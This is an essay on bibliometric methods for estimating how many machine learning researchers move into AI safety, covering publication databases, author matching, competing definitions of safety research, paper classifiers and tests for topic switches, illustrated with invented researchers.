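# Measuring how many machine learning researchers move into AI safety, from publication records

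## What publication records can and cannot show about a change of field

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to act as its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and safety evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour). The number of papers on these subjects has risen fast. Their authors could be experienced machine learning (ML) researchers who changed topic (called converts here), people new to research, or people who trained in safety from the start. Knowing who writes these papers helps show where more safety research would come from, because persuading established researchers and training new ones are quite different projects.

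Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can in principle detect a change of field because papers have dates and authors. One can put everything a person has published in order and look for the point where the subject changes. But the final percentage of researchers who moved depends heavily on choices that readers of that figure never see.

### Paper records and author records

The basic unit of publication data is the paper record. Most ML researchers post their papers on arXiv, a public server for preprints. *On the Use of ArXiv as a Dataset* (Clement, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2019) lists what an arXiv record contains, which is a title, abstract, authors, subject categories, versions and a few optional fields. The authors' names are stored as one string of text, and the record doesn't identify which person each name refers to.

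Following a career requires author records, which group the papers written by the same person. Three large databases build these from paper records. The bibliography dblp covers only computer science. Its staff split a mixed-up author page when an author complains or when they can prove that it combines several people, but dblp acknowledges that many shared names go undetected. OpenAlex, a free index of research in all fields, groups papers with a machine learning model. According to its *Authors Overview*, a profile is a set of works, from which OpenAlex computes almost everything else on the profile (institutions, topics, citation counts). Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, also uses a trained model. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) reports that it covers 205 million papers and 80 million authors, drawn from more than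 50 sources, and that people can claim and correct their own author pages.

Several of the main ML conferences run their peer review on OpenReview. Its guide *Introduction to Profiles* shows author profiles with a work history that lists position, institution, and start and end dates. Of these sources, OpenReview comes closest to providing a CV, which is useful for finding out where somebody trained.

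Careful studies combine several sources of publication records. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, merged six sources to find out whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, were moving to general machine learning conferences.

### Four decisions and one invented author

Estimating the converts' share requires deciding which papers are safety papers, which papers belong to the same person, what counts as a switch, and how to divide credit for a paper among its coauthors.

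Dana Kim, an invented researcher, has ten papers. The narrow definition of safety in the table covers only work on the misuse or misbehaviour of general-purpose models. The broad definition also covers work on the robustness and interpretability of any ML model.

| No. | Date | Subject | Authors | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2017 | Outlining organs in medical scans | 3 | no | no |
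| 2 | June 2018 | Smaller image classifiers | 4 | no | no |
| 3 | November 2019 | Altered images that fool a classifier | 2 | no | yes |
| 4 | March 2020 | Object detection | 5 | no | no |
| 5 | October 2021 | Explaining an image classifier's outputs | 4 | no | yes |
| 6 | June 2022 | Compressing language models | 5 | no | no |
| 7 | September 2023 | Prompts that get round a chatbot's refusals | 8 | yes | yes |
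| 8 | February 2024 | Models that earn reward by unintended means | 4 | yes | yes |
| 9 | October 2024 | Faster text generation | 6 | no | no |
| 10 | May 2025 | Detecting deception from a model's internals | 10 | yes | yes |

Kim has three safety papers under the narrow definition and five under the broad one. The bigger problem is that the definition changes the date of Kim's first safety paper. It is September 2023 under the narrow definition, after six papers on other subjects, and November 2019 under the broad one, after two. A study that required at least three earlier papers to count someone as a convert would include Kim only under the narrow definition.

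A hundred thousand papers are too many to sort by hand, so researchers use a classifier (a keyword list, rule or model used to decide whether a paper belongs to a topic). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 conference papers. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to filter the matches. This left a corpus (the set of papers a study collects and counts) of 6,442. Because dblp's bulk download has no abstracts, they fetched them from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview.

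A classifier's precision is the share of the papers it flags that belong to the topic, and its recall is the share of all papers on the topic that it flags. Jurgens measured a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.92 for an NLP classifier on papers from general ML conferences. So about 21 of every 100 papers it flagged were off topic, and it missed about 8 of every 100 papers on the topic.

Precision is hard to keep high when the topic is rare. An older estimate, in *The state of global AI safety research* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, put safety at 2% of all AI research. At that rate, 10,000 AI papers would include 200 about safety. A classifier that found 180 of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 9,800 would produce 180 correct hits and 98 false ones, a precision of 65%. The false hits mostly come from people who work on something else, so their records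 look like those of researchers who moved into safety from another field.

Researchers can also build a corpus partly from lists of who does safety work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended an existing safety corpus with safety-related papers from 35 labs and a number of named individuals. This is a sensible way to find the field's core but a poor way to find researchers who have moved into safety, because if Kim's employer is not on the list, papers 7, 8 and 10 may never enter the corpus.

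Even if the classifier gets all ten papers right, we still need to establish that one person wrote them. Names alone are not enough, since in March 2020 dblp distinguished 223 people called Wei Wang. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six signals that its model uses: similarity of names, co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns, and ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. Only about one profile in ten has an ORCID, so the model usually has to rely on the other five signals.

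Suppose Kim left a university vision lab for a company in 2023 and began to sign as "Dana Kim" instead of "D. Kim". Kim's co-authors, institution, topic and citations all changed at about the same time. If the software splits the record between papers 6 and 7, the data will contain a vision researcher who stopped publishing in 2022 and a new researcher who started in 2023 with a paper on chatbots. The count of researchers who changed fields will then be one too low, and the count of new researchers one too high. The opposite error, merging two people's records, can make a veteran and a student who share a name look like one researcher who changed fields.

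So author matching is probably least accurate for researchers who change fields, the group this kind of study needs to identify. This is an inference from the list of signals, not a measured error rate. Semantic Scholar may have the same problem, since its matching also uses numerical summaries of each paper's title and abstract. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, checked 100 of their OpenAlex-based author records by hand and found 96% accuracy. That is encouraging for authors in general, but the sample may include very few who changed subject, employer and collaborators within a year or so.

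Duplicates cause a smaller distortion. dblp lists a preprint and its conference version as separate entries and never merges them. If papers 7, 8 and 10 exist in both forms and paper 9 only as a preprint, counting every entry raises safety's share of Kim's output in 2023–2025 from three in four to six in seven.

Under the narrow definition, whether Kim has switched depends on the rule. If the rule requires one safety paper after earlier work on other topics, Kim switched in September 2023. Kim also counts as having switched if the rule requires most of an author's papers over 2023–2025 to be on safety, since 75% of Kim's are. Kim does not count if the rule requires more than half in each of two consecutive years, because Kim's 2024 papers are split evenly, which leaves no two consecutive years above half.

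Lu and colleagues labelled each author by the most common subfield among their papers that year and counted every change of label between active years as a move. This rule is reasonable for their very coarse labels (AI, systems, theory). If it is applied to safety with the broad definition, Kim moves in during 2019, out in 2020, in again in 2021, out in 2022 and in again in 2023. That is five moves by someone who, on any ordinary understanding, changed field once, and the count rises to seven if the tie in 2024 goes to the other topic.

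The result also depends on which people a study starts from. A cohort is a group of authors fixed by a rule before anyone examines their later papers. Jurgens selected 4,181 established NLP authors, mainly by what they had published in 2015–2020, and compared that with their record from 2021 on. (The rule also required at least one NLP paper after 2020, so it excluded people who had left NLP entirely.) A similar cohort of ML authors would show how often ML researchers move into safety. Finding what share of safety researchers are converts requires starting with people who have published safety papers and checking their earlier work. The two figures can differ widely. If 500 of 50,000 ML authors moved into safety, and the field then had 1,000 authors including them, converts would be 1% of the ML authors but half of the safety authors.

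The method of assigning credit can change the numbers most. Whole counting gives Kim three narrow safety papers. Fractional counting gives each of a paper's *n* authors 1/*n* of the credit, so Kim gets 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/10 = 0.475 of a paper. If none of Kim's co-authors is a convert, it is accurate to report either that converts took part in 100% of these three papers or that they wrote 16% of them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divided credit between institutions in a similar way for papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, and credited 438 to academic institutions and 255 to companies.

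### What never reaches the databases

Publication records don't show researchers' motives. Kim may have written the 2019 paper on fooling image classifiers out of worry about unsafe AI, and the 2023 paper because chatbots had become a good subject for getting published. The records would look the same whatever the reasons were, so calling someone a "convert" based on them can only mean that the person's topics changed.

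Companies do not publish a good deal of their research. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* lists possible reasons: a lab might not want to disclose a safety technique it finds too expensive to adopt, might fear bad publicity or misuse of the result, or might lack the time to write it up. Publication delays are also a problem. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relayed a news report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. With such an embargo, a researcher who changed topic in the autumn would appear to have changed the following year.

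Publication records can also miss work that does not take the form of a paper. Someone who moves from training models to building the software that runs safety tests may appear far down a long author list, or nowhere. Some alignment researchers publish mainly on web forums such as LessWrong. In a discussion there of the post *Publish or perish*, one of them said they had written no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work and had no immediate plans to. A conference-based count would miss that person. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* included other outlets, collecting 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's own index, and used a language model to classify them from their titles. This approach captures some of the missing output, but a count of titles doesn't show what the authors did before.

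### The evidence that exists

No known study follows individual ML authors into safety and reports what share of safety papers they write. What exists is indirect.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, linked arXiv authors to their publications elsewhere and found that roughly three-quarters of the people who first appeared in arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had published before. A safety author with no earlier arXiv papers under the same name may therefore not be a new researcher. The three-quarters figure should not be used as an estimate for AI safety, which may recruit quite differently from computer science as a whole. Lu and colleagues counted 918,862 changes of subfield within computer science, 54% of them into AI, so large movements between topics happen and can be measured. Jurgens's study is the best model for measuring them, though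 it tracks people who changed conferences, often while staying on the same subject.

Headcounts are another source, but they show the size of a workforce without showing where its members came from. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, for example, counted the equivalent of 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations doing non-technical safety work such as policy and advocacy.

Other studies start from safety papers and look at their authors. *What holds AI safety together* mapped the 1,815 co-authors of 200 hand-picked papers. Most of those with more than one affiliation had moved between institutions in mid-career, but a person can go from a university to a company without changing topic. Readers also objected that 200 papers was a narrow base and that work from fellowship programmes might be missing. Roytburg and Miller's corpus is much larger and covers ethics as well as safety. Of its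 20,690 authors, only 4,564 had two or more papers in it. The other 16,126 might be mostly established researchers trying the subject once, or mostly students on their first paper. Telling them apart would require their publication histories, which Roytburg and Miller had no reason to collect.

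## What counts as a safety paper

Authors' publication histories are useful only once we know which papers make someone a safety author. Researchers who have counted safety papers disagree about which ones qualify much more than one would guess from their totals. They define safety differently, and they use different procedures to apply their definitions to tens of thousands of titles and abstracts.

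### Three definitions of safety research

The narrow definition covers research on preventing highly capable AI systems from causing disasters. A system might pursue aims its developers did not intend (misalignment), somebody might use it to do serious harm (misuse), or people might become unable to correct it or shut it down (loss of control). Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a detailed version, drawn from published research agendas and the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. These frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that should trigger extra precautions.

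Silva and Oduro set rules for borderline cases. They count attacks on language models as safety, but put attacks on ordinary image classifiers in a separate class for reliability and explainability. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason or represent things, even if it studies a toy model. Research on explaining decisions to the people they affect counts as ethics. Research on social bias in language models also counts as ethics, unless the paper mainly treats the bias as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Under these rules, the two papers by Dana Kim, the invented researcher, on fooling image classifiers and on explaining them, both go into the reliability and explainability class.

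The best argument for the narrow definition is that companies and universities would work on reliability even if nobody worried about dangerous AI, because reliable products sell. Counting that work overstates the effort going into safety. Silva and Oduro gave reliability its own class to keep it out of the safety count.

They adopted the narrow definition because it determines which risks companies act on, but they don't much like it. They criticise AI safety for treating racism as a lesser problem than the prospect of catastrophe. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers they found mention race in the abstract, though they acknowledge that this is partly because their rules classify most papers on social bias as ethics. For anyone who considers discrimination by AI systems a safety problem, the narrow definition leaves out most of the relevant research.

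In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad definition that also includes the robustness, reliability and monitoring of ordinary systems. They worry that tying safety to human extinction excludes researchers who care about safe AI for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and puts off people who doubt predictions of extinction. They also see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where people have long tested whether systems stay reliable under unexpected conditions.

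Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers and found that the most common concern was noise and outliers, such as training data with wrong labels. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that tamper with their own reward and the few papers on existential risk. This shows that many people work on safety without discussing extinction. It is weaker evidence of how large each part of the field is, because every paper from the database search had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and searching for "robust" favours papers on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh limited this problem by excluding papers that gave no clear safety motivation.

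Some definitions are even broader. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic also searched for papers on fairness, privacy, AI ethics and AI policy.

Both the narrow and the broad definition classify a paper by its stated topic. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech (2020) instead asks whether the research would help people control very advanced AI, whatever its authors call it. Leech's examples of this "de facto" safety work include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behaviour, and a Stanford centre that worked on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment.

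Leech estimated the amount of such work from the top down. Suppose a share *C* of AI research is on making systems more capable and a share *S* is on making current systems safe. Some fraction of the capabilities work, *CS*, also helps with current safety, and some fraction of the work on current safety, *SL*, also helps with long-term safety. The relevant share of AI research is then

*C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL*

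Leech multiplied this by a rough estimate of the number of academic computer scientists working on AI (84,000 to 103,000), then discounted the result by 80% on the assumption that research aimed at something else is much less useful.

Suppose there are 90,000 academics, and use made-up values for the formula: *C* = 90%, *S* = 5%, and 10% for each of the two overlaps. The relevant share is then 1.4%, or 1,260 people. After the discount, they are equivalent to 252 people working on the problem directly. Two of Leech's headcounts for the dedicated field at the time came to about 100, so academia would have been contributing more than twice as much. But the result is proportional to *SL*, which appears in both terms and which nobody has measured. If *SL* is 1% instead of 10%, the 252 falls to 25.

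Commenters on the post mostly objected to this part of the argument. One thought alignment needs people deliberately working on it, and credited the dedicated community with about 70% of the value of all safety work. That commenter concluded that the discount should be much larger than 80%. Another said it would be strange to call animal welfare well covered just because so many academics study animals. Leech was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but had little confidence in the particular estimates.

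The de facto definition is attractive because it counts useful work whether or not it is fashionable to call it safety. But it is awkward for measuring converts. Somebody who has always worked on defending models against attacks would count as a safety researcher from the start, so they wouldn't be counted as a convert when they began writing about alignment. The definition is also hard to apply to individual papers, since an abstract rarely shows whether a result will help with a problem its authors weren't thinking about. The studies that count papers therefore all use something closer to the narrow or the broad definition.

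### From a definition to a list of papers

The simplest method is to read papers and decide which ones count. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did this for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It defines safety research narrowly, as work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

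Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed a much larger set of papers. They found 2,666 by searching Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, then read the full texts, and excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motivation, or applied only to one particular use. They kept about 14% of the papers. Reading the full text allows judgments that can't be made from an abstract, but it is slow, and the searches ended on 1 November 2023.

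Keyword searches are faster. Juric and colleagues adjusted theirs on Scopus until 90% of a sample of the results was on topic, then ran the same searches on Web of Science and Google Scholar. The 90% measures precision, not recall. They also dropped some subjects, such as verifiability, because no search for them was precise enough.

Their results, which cover 1985 to 2019, also look unlike the current field. Fuzzy systems appeared 929 times in the articles' keywords and genetic algorithms 738 times. People were trying to explain the decisions of computer systems long before chatbots, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But an author study based on these searches would count many people whom few in AI safety would recognise as colleagues.

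Keyword searches also miss papers that use different words, but citations can help find them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, groups publications into clusters by their citations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which means having a system learn what its goal should be instead of giving it a fixed one. They found eight clusters with a significant amount of relevant research. CSET describes AI safety as a "fuzzy catch-all" and does not present the three areas as a complete list.

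For *Who Cares About Trust*, CSET used the same clusters to look for research on trustworthy AI. The clusters turned up papers that contained none of the expected terms, and avoided the problems that generic words like "safety" and "security" cause in a keyword search. However, papers using the terms "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" were scattered widely across AI research, which makes clusters a poor basis for a count. The count would miss any safety papers in a cluster about robot control, and would include the unrelated papers in a cluster that is mostly about safety.

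The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also at Georgetown, maps research clusters too, but it counts safety papers with a trained classifier. ETO's staff wrote simple rules for identifying safety papers from keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication. They tested them on a development set of articles and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. They then labelled a training set with these rules and trained the classifier on the imperfect labels. The 74% minimum applies to the individual rules, not to the finished classifier, which ETO says sometimes produces false positives.

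ETO ran the classifier on the English-language AI articles in a database of over 260 million publications in all fields (CSET, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*). ETO's *Documentation* for a newer dataset shows that ETO has also applied the classifier to OpenAlex, which includes author profiles. Anyone tracking researchers' moves into safety could therefore start with these labels, if they accept a definition that ETO itself calls very broad.

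Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, trained their classifier on examples, without a written definition. They started with existing bibliographies of alignment research and added papers from a newsletter and others they had found themselves, for a total of 707 arXiv papers. For contrast, they used 1,679 arXiv papers that the first group cited but did not include. The two groups are hard to tell apart because papers that alignment researchers cite are often on closely related subjects.

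A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that similar papers get similar numbers. Kirchner and colleagues then used logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + *b*))

Here **x** is the paper's list of numbers, and the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training. The model was trained on 80% of the papers and tested on the remaining 20%.

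The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75, so a random alignment paper from the test set scores higher than a random cited paper three times out of four. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, a much easier test, and accepted posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in arXiv's AI section and kept those above 0.75. They chose this cut-off by looking at individual papers and at how the forum posts scored, and it is unrelated to the classifier's AUC, which was also 0.75. This step added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original 707. An AUC of 0.75 is not a strong basis for such a large expansion, and it doesn't show how many of the added papers were really about alignment. The selection also depends heavily on the original bibliographies, because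 the classifier selects papers that resemble those the compilers already knew about.

Roytburg and Miller combined keywords with a language model. They tested the keyword stage on 225 papers, 75 each on safety, ethics and other subjects, and it caught 91% of the safety papers. But they had taken the safety papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so recall on ordinary conference papers is probably lower. Keywords as general as "testing" and "validation" probably contributed to the 41% false-positive rate for safety, which is why they added the language model as a second stage.

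In the full run, 11,831 of the 102,329 papers matched a keyword. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged from each title and abstract whether the paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. The model's instructions described safety as the technical problem of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. They excluded papers that only apply AI to another field, and datasets or surveys that add nothing new to safety or ethics.

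Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions, and agreed with it 91% and 94% of the time. Roytburg and Miller also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Zero means no better than luck, and 1 means perfect agreement. But the reported figure rests on 111 examples, and 111 is exactly 92.5% of 120. It is probably the plain rate of agreement, in which case the real kappa is lower.

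The check also covered only papers that had matched a keyword, so it can't show what the keyword search missed. The model kept 98% of the keyword matches from ICLR but only 53% of those from NeurIPS, which is strange because both are general ML conferences that publish similar work.

The 6,442 papers that remained cover both fields. Roytburg and Miller used the keywords again to separate the two. They classed the 2,874 papers that matched only safety words as "pure" safety papers. Another 609 matched words from both lists.

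A conference tracker released in 2026 used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of keywords to classify papers. The model was given the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It put each paper in one of four classes: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class is narrow and contains 2,328 papers. A separate pass checked for ties to safety organisations. The tracker's makers published their instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can dispute a decision, but they gave no error rate with the results.

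Silva and Oduro used newer DeepSeek models to classify papers in two stages. The first stage sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences into almost the same four classes, keeping unclear cases as safety or ethics, and labelled 3,172 as safety. In the second stage, a model with much longer instructions rated whether the concern was a side note, one of two equal goals, or the main goal of each paper. Dropping the papers where it was a side note left 2,182 safety papers.

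Their validation is the most thorough among these studies. They repeated both stages on samples with a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4. The two models chose the same one of four classes for 95% of papers (kappa 0.85). The models also agreed for 85% of papers on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but with a kappa of only 0.46. Most papers pass this test, so much of the agreement could be due to chance. Two models that each passed 77% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time.

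One author then judged the disagreements. On the side-note question, the author sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. On the earlier question of whether to keep a paper at all, the author sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, and in all 18 the original model had kept a paper it should have dropped. The second stage is meant to remove such papers. This check can't find papers that both models got wrong, which is a real possibility when both have the same instructions.

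The second stage also changes how fast the field seems to have grown. Silva and Oduro's final figures show safety rising from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, about a thirteenfold increase. The first-stage figures were about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year. Adding that difference to both years gives a rise from a little over 2% to about 8%, or roughly fourfold. Safety grew quickly either way, but the thirteenfold figure depends on how many papers from 2020 pass the second stage.

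### Comparing the counts

The table leaves out studies that did not report a total number of safety papers. Shares are calculated out of all papers in the corpus. The Roytburg and Miller count covers papers that matched only safety keywords.

| Study | Corpus | Definition | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Papers from three AI companies | Narrow | 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | – |
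| Kirchner and colleagues | arXiv's AI section | Similar to known alignment papers | Up to 2022 | 4,621 | – |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783 search results | Broad | Up to November 2023 | 383 | – |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | Very broad | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from 12 conferences | Broad, without ethics | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
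| Conference tracker | 41,114 papers from 3 conferences | Narrow | 2020–2025 | 1,320 | 3.2% |
| Conference tracker | 55,794 papers from 3 conferences | Narrow | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from 10 conferences | Narrow | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

Counts of safety papers that stop before 2025 are out of date, because three-quarters of the safety papers in the tracker date from 2025 or 2026. The tracker found 9 in 2019, 26 in 2020, 31 in 2021, 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone had 999, which was 8.3% of the papers they accepted. Silva and Oduro's figures show a similar rise, with 34 papers in 2020, 126 in 2021 and 2022 combined, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Anyone who uses data ending in 2023 to study who writes safety papers will be describing a much smaller field.

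Roytburg and Miller's share requires similar caution. Their data lack the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, and 2025 was the year when safety papers were most common. About half of their corpus comes from natural language processing conferences.

For 2020–2025, the tracker's 3.2% and Silva and Oduro's 3.1% are weaker confirmation of each other than they appear. All of the tracker's papers come from three conferences, which supply only 59% of Silva and Oduro's. The rest of theirs come from AAAI (another general AI conference), three language conferences and three ethics conferences, so the two percentages are averages over different sets of papers. The studies also use very similar class names and models from the same company, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

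Even on identical corpora, two classifiers can flag the same number of papers without flagging the same ones. Suppose each flags 1,320 of the tracker's 41,114 papers, but only half of each list, 660 papers, appears on the other. The classifiers still agree on 97% of all papers, because nearly all are outside safety and both leave them out. A study of authors needs the same papers flagged, because those papers determine whose careers it examines.

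Silva and Oduro matched the titles in their corpus against Roytburg and Miller's and found 4,317 papers in both. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, excluding papers on explainability, only 27% were in Silva and Oduro's first-stage safety class. Another 31% were in reliability, 10% in ethics and 32% in general ML. The second stage removed more papers, so the overlap with Silva and Oduro's final list may be smaller. The two studies agreed on ethics papers 81% of the time.

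Roytburg and Miller count robustness as safety and Silva and Oduro mostly do not, which explains the papers in the reliability class. The 32% in general ML are harder to explain this way, because that class is meant for papers with no safety, reliability or ethics focus. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, a technique for training on old data. If they are right, close to a third of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers are false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the 91% and 94% agreement in the human check. Silva and Oduro may have misclassified some of the papers themselves. Either way, people who start from these two lists will study largely different authors.

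ETO's share is only 2%, even though a very broad definition should give a larger share than a narrow one, because its denominator is so large. *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. If these were 2% of AI research, the total was over two million articles. That total includes a great many papers that apply AI to medicine, farming or finance and would never appear at NeurIPS, and few of them are likely to be about safety even on a broad definition.

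The period also matters, because ETO's data end just before the jump in 2024. For 2019 to 2023, the tracker has only 215 safety papers among 22,661, or 0.9%. Over nearly the same years, ETO's share was about twice as large, and its count of safety papers about two hundred times as large.

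## What counts as moving into a topic

A list of safety papers doesn't show which of their authors moved into safety. One researcher might write a single safety paper and go back to other work, another might add safety to their existing research, and a third might leave their old subject for safety. Most measures of topic change in studies of scientific careers are versions of four tests.

### Four tests of a switch

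Robin Sato, another invented researcher, publishes four papers on computer vision every year from 2020 to 2025. From 2023, Sato also publishes one safety paper at the end of each year.

The simplest test looks for a first paper in the topic. Author *i* switches on the date

*t*ᵢ = date of *i*'s earliest safety paper

as long as *i* had already published at least *q* papers on other subjects. Sato had published 16, so under any reasonable choice of *q*, Sato switched in 2023.

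Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, applied a version of this test to 20 topics in physics, computer science, biology and medicine. They took two adjacent periods from OpenAlex and counted how many authors published their first paper on a topic in the later period. Authors were more likely to do so the more often they had worked, on other subjects, with people already active in the topic, and the increase from no such collaborations to one was especially large. Productive authors were also more likely to have coauthors who entered the topic on a joint paper with them. Some people who pass this test for safety will therefore be helping on a colleague's project, and may never write about safety again.

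A stricter test uses the topic share, the fraction of an author's papers in a period that are about safety:

*s*ᵢ = safety papers by *i* / all papers by *i*

An author counts as a safety researcher if *s*ᵢ, the share of their papers that are about safety, is above a threshold, often one half. Sato published 15 papers in 2023–2025, of which 3 (20%) were about safety, so Sato doesn't count at a threshold of one half. A study also needs to set a minimum number of papers per author, because an author with only one paper always has a share of 0% or 100%.

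On the narrow definition, Dana Kim wrote the same number of safety papers in those years but passes with a share of 75%. A test based on share is reasonable for studying what people mainly work on, but it is a poor way to find out who produces safety research, especially for the heads of large groups. A professor with 30 papers a year, five of them on safety, has a share of 17%.

The share test also says nothing about where people started, since someone who has only ever worked on safety passes easily. To find people who changed, a study can require a sustained rise between an early and a late period:

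Δ*s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ(late) − *s*ᵢ(early) ≥ *δ*

and require the rise to hold in each year of the late period. Sato's share goes from 0% to 20% and stays there. That passes if *δ* is 10 percentage points and fails if it is 25. This comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by moving into a field, but it takes years to apply. A researcher who turned to safety in 2025 can't have two full years of safety papers before the end of 2026, and most of the safety papers in the recent conference counts date from 2025 or later.

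The fourth test measures how far an author's work has moved. It describes each period by a vector **g**, a list of the shares of the author's papers in every topic, and takes one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

*J* = 1 − (**g**early · **g**late) / (‖**g**early‖ ‖**g**late‖)

*J* is 0 if the mix of topics is the same in both periods and 1 if the periods have no topic in common. Sato's vectors, written as (vision, safety), are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). Their cosine is 0.8/√0.68 = 0.97, so *J* is 0.03.

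That number depends on how finely the study divides the old work. If Sato's vision papers fall equally into four subtopics, the vectors become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and *J* rises to 0.11 even though Sato's papers are the same. *J* also doesn't show whether a researcher moved towards safety, so a vision researcher who switches entirely to robotics scores 1.

The table compares Sato with four other careers. Everyone in it published 12 vision papers in 2020–2022.

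| Papers in 2023–2025 | First safety paper? | Safety share above 50%? | Rise of at least 10 points? | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 vision, 1 safety | yes | no (8%) | no | under 0.01 |
| 12 vision, 3 safety (Sato) | yes | no (20%) | yes | 0.03 |
| 6 vision, 6 safety | yes | no (50%) | yes | 0.29 |
| 12 safety | yes | yes (100%) | yes | 1 |
| 12 robotics | no | no (0%) | no | 1 |

Four of these five people count as having moved into safety under the first-paper test, but only one does under the share test. Anyone reporting how many researchers moved should therefore say which test they used, and preferably give results from more than one.

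### How often and how far scientists move

These tests all require a list of topics drawn up in advance. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, instead identified topics from each scientist's own papers. They linked two of a scientist's papers if they shared at least one reference. They then used an algorithm to sort the papers into communities, with many links inside each community and few between them, and treated every community of three or more papers as a topic.

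They applied this to 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. A typical physicist had about four topics, and half of the physicists had over 70% of their papers in their three largest communities. Papers in the same community tended to share official subject codes, which is good evidence that the communities correspond to real topics.

Zeng and colleagues then measured a switching probability, the chance that two consecutive papers by the same person belong to different topics. Physicists who began their careers more recently had about as many topics as their predecessors but switched between them more often. Earlier generations tended to stay with one topic for longer before starting another, while later ones worked on several at once. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, the rise in switching disappeared,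 so it isn't a by-product of people publishing more. They found similar patterns in computer science.

This measure can make a researcher who changes field completely look much less mobile than one who keeps an old programme going. Sato's 27 papers from 2020 to 2025 form 26 consecutive pairs. The topic changes in five of them, because Sato goes back to vision after each of the first two safety papers, so the switching probability is 19%. For someone who wrote 12 vision papers and then 12 safety papers, it is 1 in 23, or 4%.

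A researcher who had recently moved into safety and had only one or two safety papers wouldn't have a safety community. The communities also aren't labeled by topic, so a study would still need a classifier to tell which are about safety.

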